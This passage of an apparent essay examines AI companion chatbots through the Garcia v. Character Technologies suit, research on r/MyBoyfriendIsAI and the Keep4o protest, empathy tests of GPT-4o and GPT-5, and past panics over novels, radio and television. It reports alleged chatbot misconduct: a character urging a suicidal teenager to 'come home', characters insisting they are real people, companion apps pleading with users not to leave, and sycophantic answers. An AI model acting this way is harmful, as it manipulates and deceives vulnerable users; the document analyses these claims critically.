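The argument from differences in kind reached a court in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts his mother's allegations. When a defendant asks an American court to dismiss a suit, the judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a case, so nothing in the next two paragraphs is a finding.

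Garcia alleged that her son began using Character.AI in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for twelve-year-olds. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of whom asked him to stay faithful to her, and to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. She said he was addicted within a couple of months. By her account, he withdrew to his room and left his basketball team. A real therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In his last exchange he wrote of coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project called his death the predictable result of months of manipulation.

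Garcia blamed the app's design as well as what its characters said. Characters showed a "typing" signal, wrote "Uhm" and often insisted they were real people. She also sued Google. By her account, Google had refused on safety grounds to release an earlier chatbot by the app's founders, and later supplied their new company with the computing power it needed.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025 and dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But the company had argued mostly by analogy with video-game characters and social media, and she wanted it to explain how a chatbot resembled them. Garcia's side argued, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, that speech requires an intention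 to convey a message and that a language model has no intentions in the human sense. Conway did not adopt that view. She declined to treat the output as speech "at this stage", so the company could argue the point again later.

She also treated the app as a product, so Garcia could sue over defects such as the lack of age checks, but not over ideas the characters expressed. The legal scholar Eric Goldman attacks both parts of the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He sides with FIRE on speech and adds that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. He cites an Illinois court that refused to let players sue the gaming platform Roblox for addicting them, reasoning that "addictive" seemed to be another way of saying "engaging". EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of the people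 who build and use it.

Goldman's objection is strong when the supposed defect is something a character wrote, but weaker when it is a missing age check, because that defect would exist before any character wrote anything.

No court decided either question. Character.AI's two founders and Google joined the company in the settlement of January 2026, and Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants settled four other cases. Reuters said in *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) that it could not obtain the terms. According to JURIST, the judge gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. The settlement did not establish what caused the death, so Garcia's account and the company's denial both remain unproven.

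### Could harm, does harm

Sceptics reply that showing a design could hurt people does not prove that it hurts many of them. The farewell experiments measured behaviour over seconds, the map of traits is largely hypotheses, and no jury tested Garcia's evidence. Companions also comfort people. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did, but also one in which the heaviest users of chatbots were lonelier.

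One answer is that averages hide the people most at risk. The American Institute for Boys and Men thinks the danger is concentrated among heavy users, who are often already isolated, and a small group like this could deteriorate badly without changing the average across millions of users. That is plausible, but it is a reason to study heavy users rather than evidence that chatbots harm them, and isolation might explain the heavy use.

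A better reply, from Knox and colleagues, is that a causal hypothesis can guide design before anyone has confirmed it. Flourish never pleaded with simulated users to stay, so a companion app can evidently do without the pleas. Users would lose very little if they were removed, even if the pleas turned out to be harmless, and modest evidence is enough to justify a precaution with so small a downside. A ban on companions for adults would need evidence that they do more harm than good, because it would take away whatever comfort they give. Knox and colleagues do not ask for a ban, but they want companies to build companions that encourage other friendships, and to publish a plan at launch for what happens to users when the product closes.

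## The case that users make for themselves

People attached to chatbots defend themselves mostly in public, and researchers have concentrated on two places where they do so. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is a Reddit forum for people with AI partners of any gender. Keep4o is a protest on the social network X that began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the ChatGPT model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users in these places say that the bond helps them, that they know they are talking to a machine, and that adults may choose their own company. They add that removing a model without notice harms them, and that critics talk about them without talking to them.

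### "It helps me"

The simplest argument is based on experience. A user has felt calmer or less lonely since she began talking to a chatbot, so she concludes that the relationship is good for her and that strangers have no grounds to object.

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 of the Reddit forum's top-ranked posts, written between December 2024 and August 2025. Few members seem to have gone looking for a partner. About 10 per cent of the posts described a relationship that began by accident, most often while the writer was using the chatbot for a practical task, and 6.5 per cent described a deliberate search. The rest did not describe how a relationship began. For *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) interviewed Vera, a married woman of 44 who first used AI for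 small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food and now has a romance with a customised version of Claude.

The posts reported these effects, among others:

| Effect reported | Share of all posts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Life clearly better overall | 25.4 |
| Less loneliness | 12.2 |
| Better mental health | 6.2 |
| Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5 |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6 |
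| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3 |
| Life clearly worse overall | 3.0 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7 |

Some of the individual accounts are hard to dismiss. A member with borderline personality disorder described searching every conversation for an insult, but not when talking to the chatbot, which leaves more energy for human friends. Another said a companion had helped them cut down on alcohol.

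Posts that reported a clear benefit outnumbered those that reported clear harm by eight to one, but that ratio is weak evidence about users in general. Reddit gave the researchers only the posts that members had voted up, on a forum that welcomes happy stories, and people who gave up on their chatbots had little reason to stay and write. More than two-thirds of the posts did not address the overall effect. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a second language model repeat the classification, its results matched the first model's only moderately well.

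Even an honest and typical user may misjudge how a chatbot affects them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, most participants said the relationship had done them good. One was unsure whether the chatbot had given "the right answer or just the answer I wanted to hear". A sycophantic chatbot would satisfy its users whether or not its advice was good.

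Testimony of harm has the same weakness. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports from users and people close to them. People who answer a survey about harm are no more typical than people who post pictures of their wedding to an AI, and neither group can know what would have happened without the chatbot. A hospital stay or a lost job is easier to verify than a feeling of calm, but its cause is just as uncertain. Anyone who accepts one kind of story and dismisses the other should therefore explain why. The users' accounts are enough to refute the claim that these bonds only do harm, but they cannot show that the bonds help most people.

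### "I know it is a machine"

Many critics suspect that anyone who loves a chatbot is deluded. Users reply that they know exactly what it is, so their feelings do not rest on a mistake and nobody needs to correct them. "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him", wrote one member of the Reddit forum. Another said that regularly questioning a companion called Wren about its code had led them to fall in love.

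This fits the view of Voinea and colleagues that attachment can be a kind of make-believe, though the figures fit it less neatly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues put 42 per cent of posts in a category for treating the chatbot as humanlike with "strong suspension of disbelief", and 7.5 per cent in one for conscious role-play. Under 2 per cent clearly distinguished the companion from a person, and about 1 per cent treated it as fully human. Theatre audiences also suspend disbelief, so the 42 per cent is not a measure of delusion. But a post written as part of the make-believe does not show whether its writer believes it the rest of the time.

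The forum's moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because they find it derails conversation, so a member who thinks her partner is conscious has to say so elsewhere. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, found a smaller group of writers who wondered whether their partners could develop wills of their own.

Many users know that their companion is software, which answers the charge that they are deluded. It does not answer the charge that they are dependent, because a person can understand how a slot machine works and still lose the rent money on it. Nor does knowing the facts stop the emotional response. One forum member called a companion "'just' code" and, in the same post, worried about forcing her into a relationship.

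### Who joined Keep4o, and why

The remaining arguments come largely from the protest over GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed in August 2025, restored within days, and retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. Three studies examined what people wrote, and they cover very different periods.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6 per cent did both. One user felt that their companion could not survive a change of model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another, who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its loss without notice "a huge blow".

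The posts came from only 381 accounts, ten of which wrote 28 per cent of them. Percentages of posts therefore can't be treated as percentages of protesters, let alone of GPT-4o users.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is much broader, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the protest was about, to sort the 57,419 intelligible posts by main theme. The largest theme, at 15.3 per cent, was OpenAI's handling of the dispute and whether users could trust the company. Experiences with GPT-4o made up 14.9 per cent, collective action such as petitions 10.9 per cent, and user rights and the governance of AI 9.7 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the posts fitted no theme, and only 2.3 per cent were mainly about switching to something else.

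About 40 per cent of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 per cent appealed to trust or an ongoing relationship, 29 per cent to users' rights, and 28 per cent to the lack of an equal replacement (a post could give two reasons). These shares are approximate. One person rechecked 200 posts, for the reasons only, and agreement with the language models was fair but far from complete. The shares still suggest that Keep4o was more than heartbreak or an ordinary customer complaint.

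In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Part of the gap arises because almost a third of the English posts were jokes, memes or other remarks that fitted no category. Excluding such posts in both languages still leaves a wide gap, of 91 to 56 per cent. Naito attributes it to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships but did not test this, and the sample is small and almost all from X. Japanese users may have felt the loss more, or may only have written about it more openly. Either way, studies confined to English posts may not reflect users elsewhere.

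### "Adults may choose"

The argument from choice is a familiar liberal one. Adults may keep whatever company they like if they harm nobody else, talking to a chatbot harms nobody else, and so nobody should take the chatbot away. One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". A member of the Reddit forum said that he was a grown man, retired, and could do as he pleased.

Lai used a keyword search to see whether complaints about lost choice went with demands for rights. The search found only 72 explicit complaints about lost choice, though it missed many that human readers noticed. In 31 posts, users described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", and about half of these posts also used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts that did not explicitly complain of lost choice. Milder complaints about lost choice showed no such association, and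 expressions of grief were about equally common in all groups. Lai suspects reactance, the tendency to resist harder when somebody openly takes a freedom away. That may be right, but 31 posts are very few, and people who write "forced" may already think in terms of rights.

Users are mostly right that nobody else gets hurt. In the Reddit posts, 2 per cent reported damage to relationships with other people and 3 per cent reported improvement. A boyfriend who dislikes his girlfriend's chatbot may have a real grievance, but it would not justify a law.

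The conclusion combines two different demands. Freedom of choice is a strong argument that the state should not forbid adults an AI companion, though it does not extend to children. It does not establish that a company should keep supplying a particular model, just as a reader's freedom to read a magazine does not oblige the publisher to keep printing it.

Some users have reduced the second demand accordingly. A petition of November 2026, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, asks OpenAI to keep an old voice feature as an option beside the new one, and says this is not a request for the company to "stop innovating". *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a Keep4o supporter's proposal, published on 7 October 2026, that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that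 others could run it. The supporter compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Time is short, because other companies' software will also lose access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

Releasing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running an old model forever. But the company could then no longer correct the model's faults or withdraw it, which matters if the faults are dangerous.

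It is also unclear how free the choice is. One forum member reported applying for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to a companion on GPT-4o. People make sacrifices like that for those they love and for things they cannot give up, and it is unclear from the post which this was. Companies are badly placed to argue that their users choose freely if their products show pleading messages to people who try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that several companion apps do this.

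### "You took it away without warning"

The complaint about sudden removal needs fewer assumptions. People had come to rely on GPT-4o, its disappearance hurt them, and OpenAI could have foreseen this, so it owed them notice and time to prepare. The argument holds even if the attachment was bad for them, since even a doctor who thinks a patient should come off a sedative will usually reduce the dose gradually.

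There is plenty of evidence of distress. One user Lai quotes, addressing a companion named Hugh, regretted never having had "a chance to say goodbye". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for AI companions, found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure than people who lost a companion to an update or a shutdown. Users who thought a change could be undone got stuck in repeated attempts to repair the companion. If that holds for GPT-4o, bringing the model back and then retiring it may have been hard on some of the people its return was meant to console.

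Notice does not prevent protest, however. OpenAI gave about two weeks' warning of the retirement in February 2026, and Wu recorded more posts around that date than at any other time in the eight months. The peak may not reflect greater distress, because a warning also gives people time to organise. But it suggests that many protesters objected to the loss itself, so longer notice would not have satisfied them.

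Nobody knows how long the grief lasted. The studies by Lai and Naito end within days of the first removal, and public posts are a poor measure of distress because people write them for an audience. Naito also argues that any restrictions should come before users become attached to a model, because after that a company will find it hard to change or withdraw the model, even for safety reasons. The protesters would dislike this conclusion, but the two positions are compatible in most cases. A company can give months of notice for a routine retirement and reserve abrupt removal for a model that is putting people in danger.

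### Was GPT-4o more empathic?

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their predecessor's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. They included a grieving person, a lonely pensioner who was growing dependent on the chatbot, and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Every model received the same messages five times, which produced 2,100 replies. An automated judge, itself built on a language model, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Three of them bear most directly on the dispute:

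| Quality (average score) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: recognising and responding to feelings | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection: noticing danger and responding to it | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety: avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough that chance alone would produce them about one time in nine. GPT-4o was the most cautious about giving advice and the worst at noticing danger, and those differences were very unlikely to be chance. In the conversation with the 17-year-old, its average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never dropped below 7.8. That comparison used only five runs per model, but the result is awkward for people who want GPT-4o back, particularly those who relied on it in a crisis.

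Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more in quality and that people remember the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users mounted no comparable campaign for it. They answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which is possible but untested.

The empathy result is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. All three models scored close to 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The study did not include the full GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

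Human raters have not consistently preferred either GPT-4o or GPT-5. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts scored replies to 50 real requests for advice and rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on nearly every scale except sycophancy, though the two models were about equal overall. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people comparing texts from the two models favoured GPT-5 for empathy about 69 per cent of the time. These raters disagreed considerably, and one preferred GPT-4o on four of six qualities. An AI judge chose GPT-5 at least 90 per cent of the time on every quality. If human readers differ that much, an automated score could easily fail to reflect a warmth that some of them find in GPT-4o, and those people would be the most likely to join a campaign for it.

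The general claim that newer models are less empathic therefore has little support so far. But these tests do not refute the protesters' personal claim to have lost a manner of speaking they had known for months, because they measured only how a model answers a stranger. A new model could be equally empathic and still not make up for that loss.

### "You talk about us, not with us"

Finally, users complain that journalists, researchers and companies describe them without consulting them. They argue that people who haven't asked them are likely to get the facts wrong, so users should have a say in what others conclude and decide about them. Wu found that 13 per cent of the posts that made an explicit demand objected to portrayals of users as, for instance, addicted, delusional or fake. The protesters had some provocation. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and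 a member of the company's technical staff later wrote of the model, "I hope it dies soon".

The complaint also applies to sympathetic research. Wu, Lai, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues all studied posts without asking the people who wrote them any questions.

Interviews with users turn up things that counting posts would miss. Rob, a software engineer who moderates a Reddit forum on AI partners, told Tait that his relationship began while he was caring for two sick relatives and his family and friends were failing him. He said that if a good friend had offered to talk it over at lunch, he would have gone. His realistic alternative to the chatbot at that time was having no one to talk to. Tait also questioned the chatbots, and Vera's replied that her self-esteem had improved. That answer adds nothing to Vera's own account, because the program was writing as a devoted partner she had helped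 to create.

Users know best why they started using an AI companion and what the relationship feels like, but they know no better than anyone else whether it will leave them lonelier in two years or how it affects other people. A fair consultation would also have to include people who tried a companion and gave it up, who are the least likely to post on a fan forum or under a protest hashtag.

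## What happened with novels, radio and television

Chatbot users complain that critics talk about them without asking them. Novel readers, radio serial listeners and television fans had reason to make the same complaint before them, and there is now some evidence on whether their critics were right.

### Novels

German critics of the late eighteenth century called reading one novel after another *Lesesucht* (reading addiction) or *Lesewut* (reading mania). Lending libraries had made novels cheap to borrow, and the critics worried most about women, servants and the young, who might neglect their duties or expect life to resemble a romance. Orben notes that people also linked the mania to recklessness and immorality. In 1791 the educator Karl Gottfried Bauer warned that sitting still while the imagination raced caused flatulence and constipation. The bookseller Johann Georg Heinzmann thought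 German novel-reading as remarkable as the French Revolution. The critics relied on medical theory and anecdote for evidence.

Critics had a more serious concern about Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself after the woman he loves marries another man. Young men copied his blue coat and yellow waistcoat, and according to Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide*, Leipzig banned the costume a year after the novel was published. Newspapers soon reported that readers were copying his suicide too. In 1777 a seventeen-year-old in Kiel died by suicide with the novel on his table and left a note asking for a burial like Werther's.

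Such cases are real but few. A keyword search of digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers produced 7,473 articles, of which only 12 described particular suicides that the press connected with the book. These articles included eight cases that scholars had not listed, the last in 1903. Far more articles mentioned an epidemic. In 1915, one newspaper reported a saying that the novel had caused more suicides than it contained letters.

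A book found beside a body does not prove that the book caused the death, and historians have since rejected at least one of the famous cases. But the count may also be too low, because one newspaper said in 1777 that it was withholding other cases to spare the families. Without reliable suicide figures for the period, nobody can confirm or rule out the epidemic. The sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" in 1974 while studying news reports of real suicides. The evidence for imitation is much stronger for such reports than for fiction, where a review of 34 studies of films, plays, television and music found mixed results.

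British moralists aimed many of their warnings about novels at women. In *Sermons to Young Women* (1766), the Scottish minister James Fordyce wrote that some novels were so shameful that a woman who could bear to read them "must in her soul be a prostitute", though he said he had not read them himself. Mary Wollstonecraft, who wanted women to have a serious education, also thought that novels taught them to live by feeling, but she preferred novels to no reading at all. The critics may have been wrong about who read novels. In the records of booksellers in the English Midlands, the literary historian Jan Fergus found more men than women among the customers for novels.

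Jane Austen answered the critics in *Northanger Abbey*, which appeared in 1817, a few months after her death. The narrator breaks off the story to complain that even novelists join in the abuse of novels, and imagines a young lady who puts her book down in embarrassment and says it is "only a novel". The narrator replies that such books display "the greatest powers of the mind". Austen still concedes part of the charge. Her heroine, Catherine Morland, has read so many Gothic novels that she suspects her host of murdering his wife. She is wrong, and ashamed of the idea, but she is partly right about his character, because he is a cruel man who throws her out when he learns that she is not rich.

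### Radio

Americans owned 1.5 million radio sets in 1923 and 44 million by 1940, according to figures Orben quotes. Parents felt unable to keep radio away from their children. "No locks will keep this intruder out", complained Sidonie Gruenberg of the Child Study Association of America in 1935, although she observed that the cinema, the telephone and the cheap paperback had alarmed parents in much the same way. Time's *Education* describes a group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, who said that children's programmes "shatter nerves" and "teach bad grammar". When the mothers asked the children to vote on the programmes, the children chose thrillers.

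Orben's essay opens with a 1941 study by the paediatrician Mary Preston, published in a medical journal, that supported these fears. Preston compared children aged six to sixteen who consumed more crime dramas with those who consumed fewer, and found that the heavier consumers were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. She thought many of them took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink".

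Preston's comparison cannot show that the dramas made the children ill. Children who are anxious or whose parents are seldom at home may listen more, and they could sleep badly even without a radio. The diagnosis of addiction is also doubtful. If more than half of the children counted as severely addicted, she probably included many who simply liked the programmes.

Most experts who spoke to the press disagreed with her. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, reviewed popular and scientific periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that most experts considered the thrillers harmless, or even a useful emotional outlet. The experts had little research to support them either. *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys* quotes an Australian psychologist, Dr Martin, who saw no danger to "the average healthy youngster". With a murder in Queensland in mind, he conceded that a thriller might affect an "odd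 half-witted or psychopathic listener", but he offered no way to tell how many such listeners there were.

A research review, *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941), was more cautious than either side. Children in juvenile court often blamed gangster programmes for what they had done. But in neighbourhoods with a lot of delinquency, delinquent and law-abiding boys liked much the same programmes, so the review called for far more research before anyone concluded that radio caused delinquency.

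Some of the reassurance came from people with a stake in the programmes. Josette Frank, also of the Child Study Association, told parents in a pamphlet that they would probably learn to use the newest media as they had learned to use books (Frank, 1949). She was a serious educator, but *Therapeutic Horror* recounts that she had also worked with the producer of the radio serial *The Adventures of Superman*.

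According to Dennis, psychologists made no significant effort to study violence in the media until television arrived. Later work on films and television suggests that the parents' worries about fear were justified, at least for some children. *Fear and the Media* reports a survey in which more than a quarter of respondents still felt the effects of something frightening they had watched, on average, six years earlier. Some refused to swim in the sea after seeing *Jaws*.

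### The Martian panic

The best-known story of a credulous audience, the panic over Orson Welles's *The War of the Worlds*, is also the most disputed. Welles broadcast it on 30 October 1938 as news flashes interrupting a programme of dance music. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* collects the headlines that followed, including "Radio Fake Scares Nation".

Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, studied the listeners and published *The Invasion from Mars* (Cantril, 1940). According to PsyBlog's *Invasion From Mars*, he interviewed 135 people in New Jersey and estimated that six million Americans had heard the broadcast, 1.7 million had taken it for news and 1.2 million had been frightened. Even on his figures, four listeners in five were not frightened. Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth* adds that the 1.2 million included people who were merely "disturbed"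 or "excited", words that Cantril never defined. Time's *Radio*, a review of the book, nevertheless described 1.2 million listeners who "ran for the exits", watched the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. According to the publisher's summary of Cantril's book, several thousand people ran into the street, drove off or called the police.

Later historians think that even Cantril exaggerated the panic. The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth* discusses a book by A. Brad Schwartz, who found that Cantril had deliberately interviewed too many frightened people and ignored survey data from listeners who knew the broadcast was a play. According to Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow go further, saying that almost nobody was fooled and that newspapers exaggerated the story because radio was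 a rival. Schwartz doubts that newspapers had this motive, since their sales rose as radio spread.

Poynter also quotes Frank Stanton of the network CBS, who recalled that most people had not heard the programme and that those who had took it as a prank. Stanton is not a neutral witness, because CBS had broadcast the play and he was one of the directors of the Princeton project behind Cantril's book. The researchers also had something to gain. Pacific Standard's *Invaders in Our Living Room* argues that social psychology and radio, both young, used the episode to establish themselves.

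Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Hadley Cantril Studied Hysteria After ‘War of the Worlds’* reports Cantril's more useful finding, that listeners were better at working out the truth if they turned to another station than if they rang a friend, who might be listening to the same play. An eleven-year-old girl stayed calm because she knew H. G. Wells's books.

### The women who listened to serials

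By the early 1940s, daytime radio serials had a loyal audience of at least 20 million American women, and critics feared that listening would harm their minds. In her memoir *Tune In Tomorrow*, the serial actress Higby (1968) quotes Louis Berg, a New York psychiatrist who published a pamphlet at his own expense accusing the serials' writers of exploring "the dark alleys of human corruption".

In *On Borrowed Experience* (1941), Herta Herzog, who had worked on Cantril's study, reported interviews with 100 women in New York who each followed between two and 22 radio serials. When a woman said the interview was making her miss her favourite, the interviewer offered to listen with her, and saw some women talk back to the radio and warn the hero. A newly married woman who was unhappy living with her in-laws said of the programmes, "I can cry with them." Others used the serials to experience romances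 they no longer expected to have, or to find advice on managing a family. A maid with no friends or relatives followed 22 serials and dreaded Sundays, when there were none.

Herzog took these women seriously but did not champion them. She thought the relief lasted only as long as the programme, and wondered whether they would be more frustrated later as a result. But she had interviewed only devoted listeners, so she could not compare them with anyone else.

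Many people supposed that radio serials filled a gap in the lives of isolated women. Herzog tested this in a chapter of *Radio Research 1942-1943* (Lazarsfeld and Stanton, 1944), using several surveys, the largest of 5,325 women in Iowa. Listeners had been to church about as often as non-listeners in the previous fortnight. They had been to slightly fewer other gatherings but had seen slightly more films. In an Ohio county, 46 per cent of listeners and 47 per cent of non-listeners belonged to a club or similar organisation. Herzog concluded that there was "no vacuum in the lives of listeners" for the serials to fill.

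The listeners did differ in other ways. They had less schooling, and among 300 Ohio women, 32 per cent of listeners did not vote in the 1940 presidential election, against 18 per cent of non-listeners. Herzog suspected that listeners were more absorbed in private life, but she did not claim that the serials had kept them at home. She warned against that kind of inference by asking "Which is cause and which effect?" about delinquent children, who went to the cinema more often than others.

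### Television

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described in the journal *Psychiatry* how a television host talks into the camera as if to one person, then pauses for an answer that the viewer at home gives in her head. They called this para-social interaction. Over months it can grow into a parasocial relationship. The performer controls the exchange, and the viewer can do little except stop watching.

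Horton and Wohl's most striking example was the radio show *The Lonesome Gal*, whose host spoke to each male listener as her darling. Thousands wrote to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl still regarded most parasocial bonds as an ordinary addition to social life, and called them pathological only when they replaced social life and defied reality.

The theory was based on watching programmes, and researchers took decades to test it properly. In 1985 Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell measured how strongly viewers felt attached to local newsreaders and found no link with loneliness. That counts against the idea that parasocial bonds are mainly a substitute for friends, although a newsreader is a much less intimate companion than the Lonesome Gal.

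The public worried more about children. Britons spoke of "telly addicts", as Cashmore recalls in *Mediaphobia*. Time's *Pediatrics* reported on 30 children at two American air force bases with headaches, fatigue and stomach aches, which doctors blamed on three to six hours of television every weekday. These children's parents had already taken them to a doctor, so their cases are little guide to healthy children who watched as much. *Television Addiction* (Smith, 1983), a doctoral dissertation, describes itself as the first systematic attempt to document television addiction. By then, Americans had been watching television for more than 30 years.

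Hilde Himmelweit and her colleagues had gathered better evidence much earlier, for *Television and the Child* (1958). They compared more than 1,800 English children, matching each child who had television at home with one of the same age, sex, intelligence and social class who did not. In Norwich they also tested children before television arrived and again after some families had bought a set, to see which differences already existed. The viewers watched for nearly two hours a day, mostly in place of radio, comics and the cinema. Some programmes frightened them, but they were no more aggressive than the other children. The heaviest viewers tended to be insecure or have few friends, which the team saw largely as a cause of their viewing.

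*Television in the Lives of Our Children* (Schramm, 1961) reached a similar conclusion in North America, finding that television harmed some children in some conditions, helped others, and probably had little effect on most. The study's main funder was an educational broadcasting organisation, which Schramm said had not tried to influence the conclusions.

Such findings did not calm the argument in the United States, where violence among the young was a political issue. A government task force on the media called television violence "one major contributory factor" in violent behaviour. Orben complains that it did so without good evidence and in spite of Himmelweit's results. There was some evidence for a link, however, from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who had shown in the early 1960s that small children who watched a film of an adult beating an inflatable doll often beat the doll themselves.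 Critics replied that hitting a toy made for hitting is not the same as hurting a person.

In 1969 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, set up a committee with a research budget of a million dollars to review the question. His department sent the broadcasters a list of 40 candidates and let them object to anyone they thought unsuitable. NBC, ABC and the broadcasters' trade association rejected seven, including Bandura and Leonard Berkowitz, another leading researcher on aggression. CBS declined to reject anyone. Five of the twelve people appointed worked for the networks or had worked for them in the past.

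In January 1972 the committee reported tentative evidence that violent television made some children more aggressive, mainly those already inclined to aggression. The wording was so guarded that the *New York Times* ran the headline "TV Violence Held Unharmful to Youth". Several researchers whose studies the committee had funded protested, and that March the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, told the Senate that the evidence was strong enough to justify action. The veto that had kept some researchers off the committee gave people good reason to distrust its cautious conclusion, though it did not prove those researchers right about television.

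Later research has had mixed results. Psychologists observed children in a remote Canadian town before television arrived in 1973, and found that they hit and shoved each other more often two years after it came. A similar study on the island of St Helena, which got television in 1995, found no rise in antisocial behaviour. Both results may be correct, because St Helena was a close-knit place where adults kept an eye on children.

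### Asking the audience

Most of these studies treated the audience as passive, but Janice Radway's *Reading the Romance* (1984) looked at how readers chose their books. Radway spent time with a group of keen romance readers in an American town, most of them wives and mothers who bought their books on the advice of the same shop assistant. She found that they were choosy, although critics had assumed that such women accepted whatever the publishers printed. They disliked brutal heroes, preferred intelligent heroines, and often read the ending first to check that the book was safe to start.

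Radway's readers also told her that the act of reading mattered as much as the story. For an hour, a woman with a book was unavailable to a family that otherwise expected her to look after everybody. Radway saw a small protest in this, but she also feared that the books made an unequal marriage easier to put up with. Many of the women would have rejected that second conclusion, and interviews with a few dozen customers of one bookshop could not settle whether it was right. The interviews did establish a purpose for the reading that nobody could have found in the novels themselves.

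Television viewers knew that other people looked down on them. In the early 1980s the Dutch-based scholar Ien Ang placed an advertisement in a women's magazine saying that she liked the American serial *Dallas* but often got odd reactions, and asked readers to write to her. She received 42 replies, and many of the writers who loved the programme apologised for it or insisted that they watched it ironically.

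In *Fandom as Pathology* (1992), Joli Jensen examined where that contempt comes from. She argued that writers on fans kept returning to two figures, the obsessed loner and the hysterical crowd. They based the loner on people such as John Lennon's murderer, and explained ordinary fans as milder versions of the loner, making up for an empty life with an imaginary relationship. Jensen compared fans with people whose enthusiasms carry more prestige. A professor who devotes a career to James Joyce, collects rare editions and travels to Dublin is called a scholar, while someone who does as much for a pop singer is called a fan and may be thought unwell. She attributed the difference mainly to the social standing of the object and how openly the person shows emotion.

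Jensen did not survey fans for her essay, so she could not say how many were lonely or ill. Her comparison of fans with Joyce scholars also works less well for a fan who believes that a singer loves them back. But she gave researchers a practical check on their own prejudice, which was to ask whether they would accept the same description of themselves and their friends.

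## Games, social media and the limits of historical comparison

Players of *Dungeons & Dragons* faced much the same contempt as the fans Jensen describes, but their critics also blamed the game for deaths. The players organised in response, and some of their arguments have reappeared in the dispute over chatbots.

### Dungeons & Dragons

In *Dungeons & Dragons*, a role-playing game first published in 1974, a few people sit round a table and improvise an adventure, using dice and a rulebook to settle what happens to their characters. In August 1979 James Dallas Egbert, a sixteen-year-old student, disappeared from Michigan State University. A private detective told reporters that Egbert was lost in the steam tunnels under the campus, where he had gone to play the game. Egbert turned up in Louisiana about a month later. Cardwell (1994), in *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games*, notes that investigators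 never found anyone on campus who had played with him.

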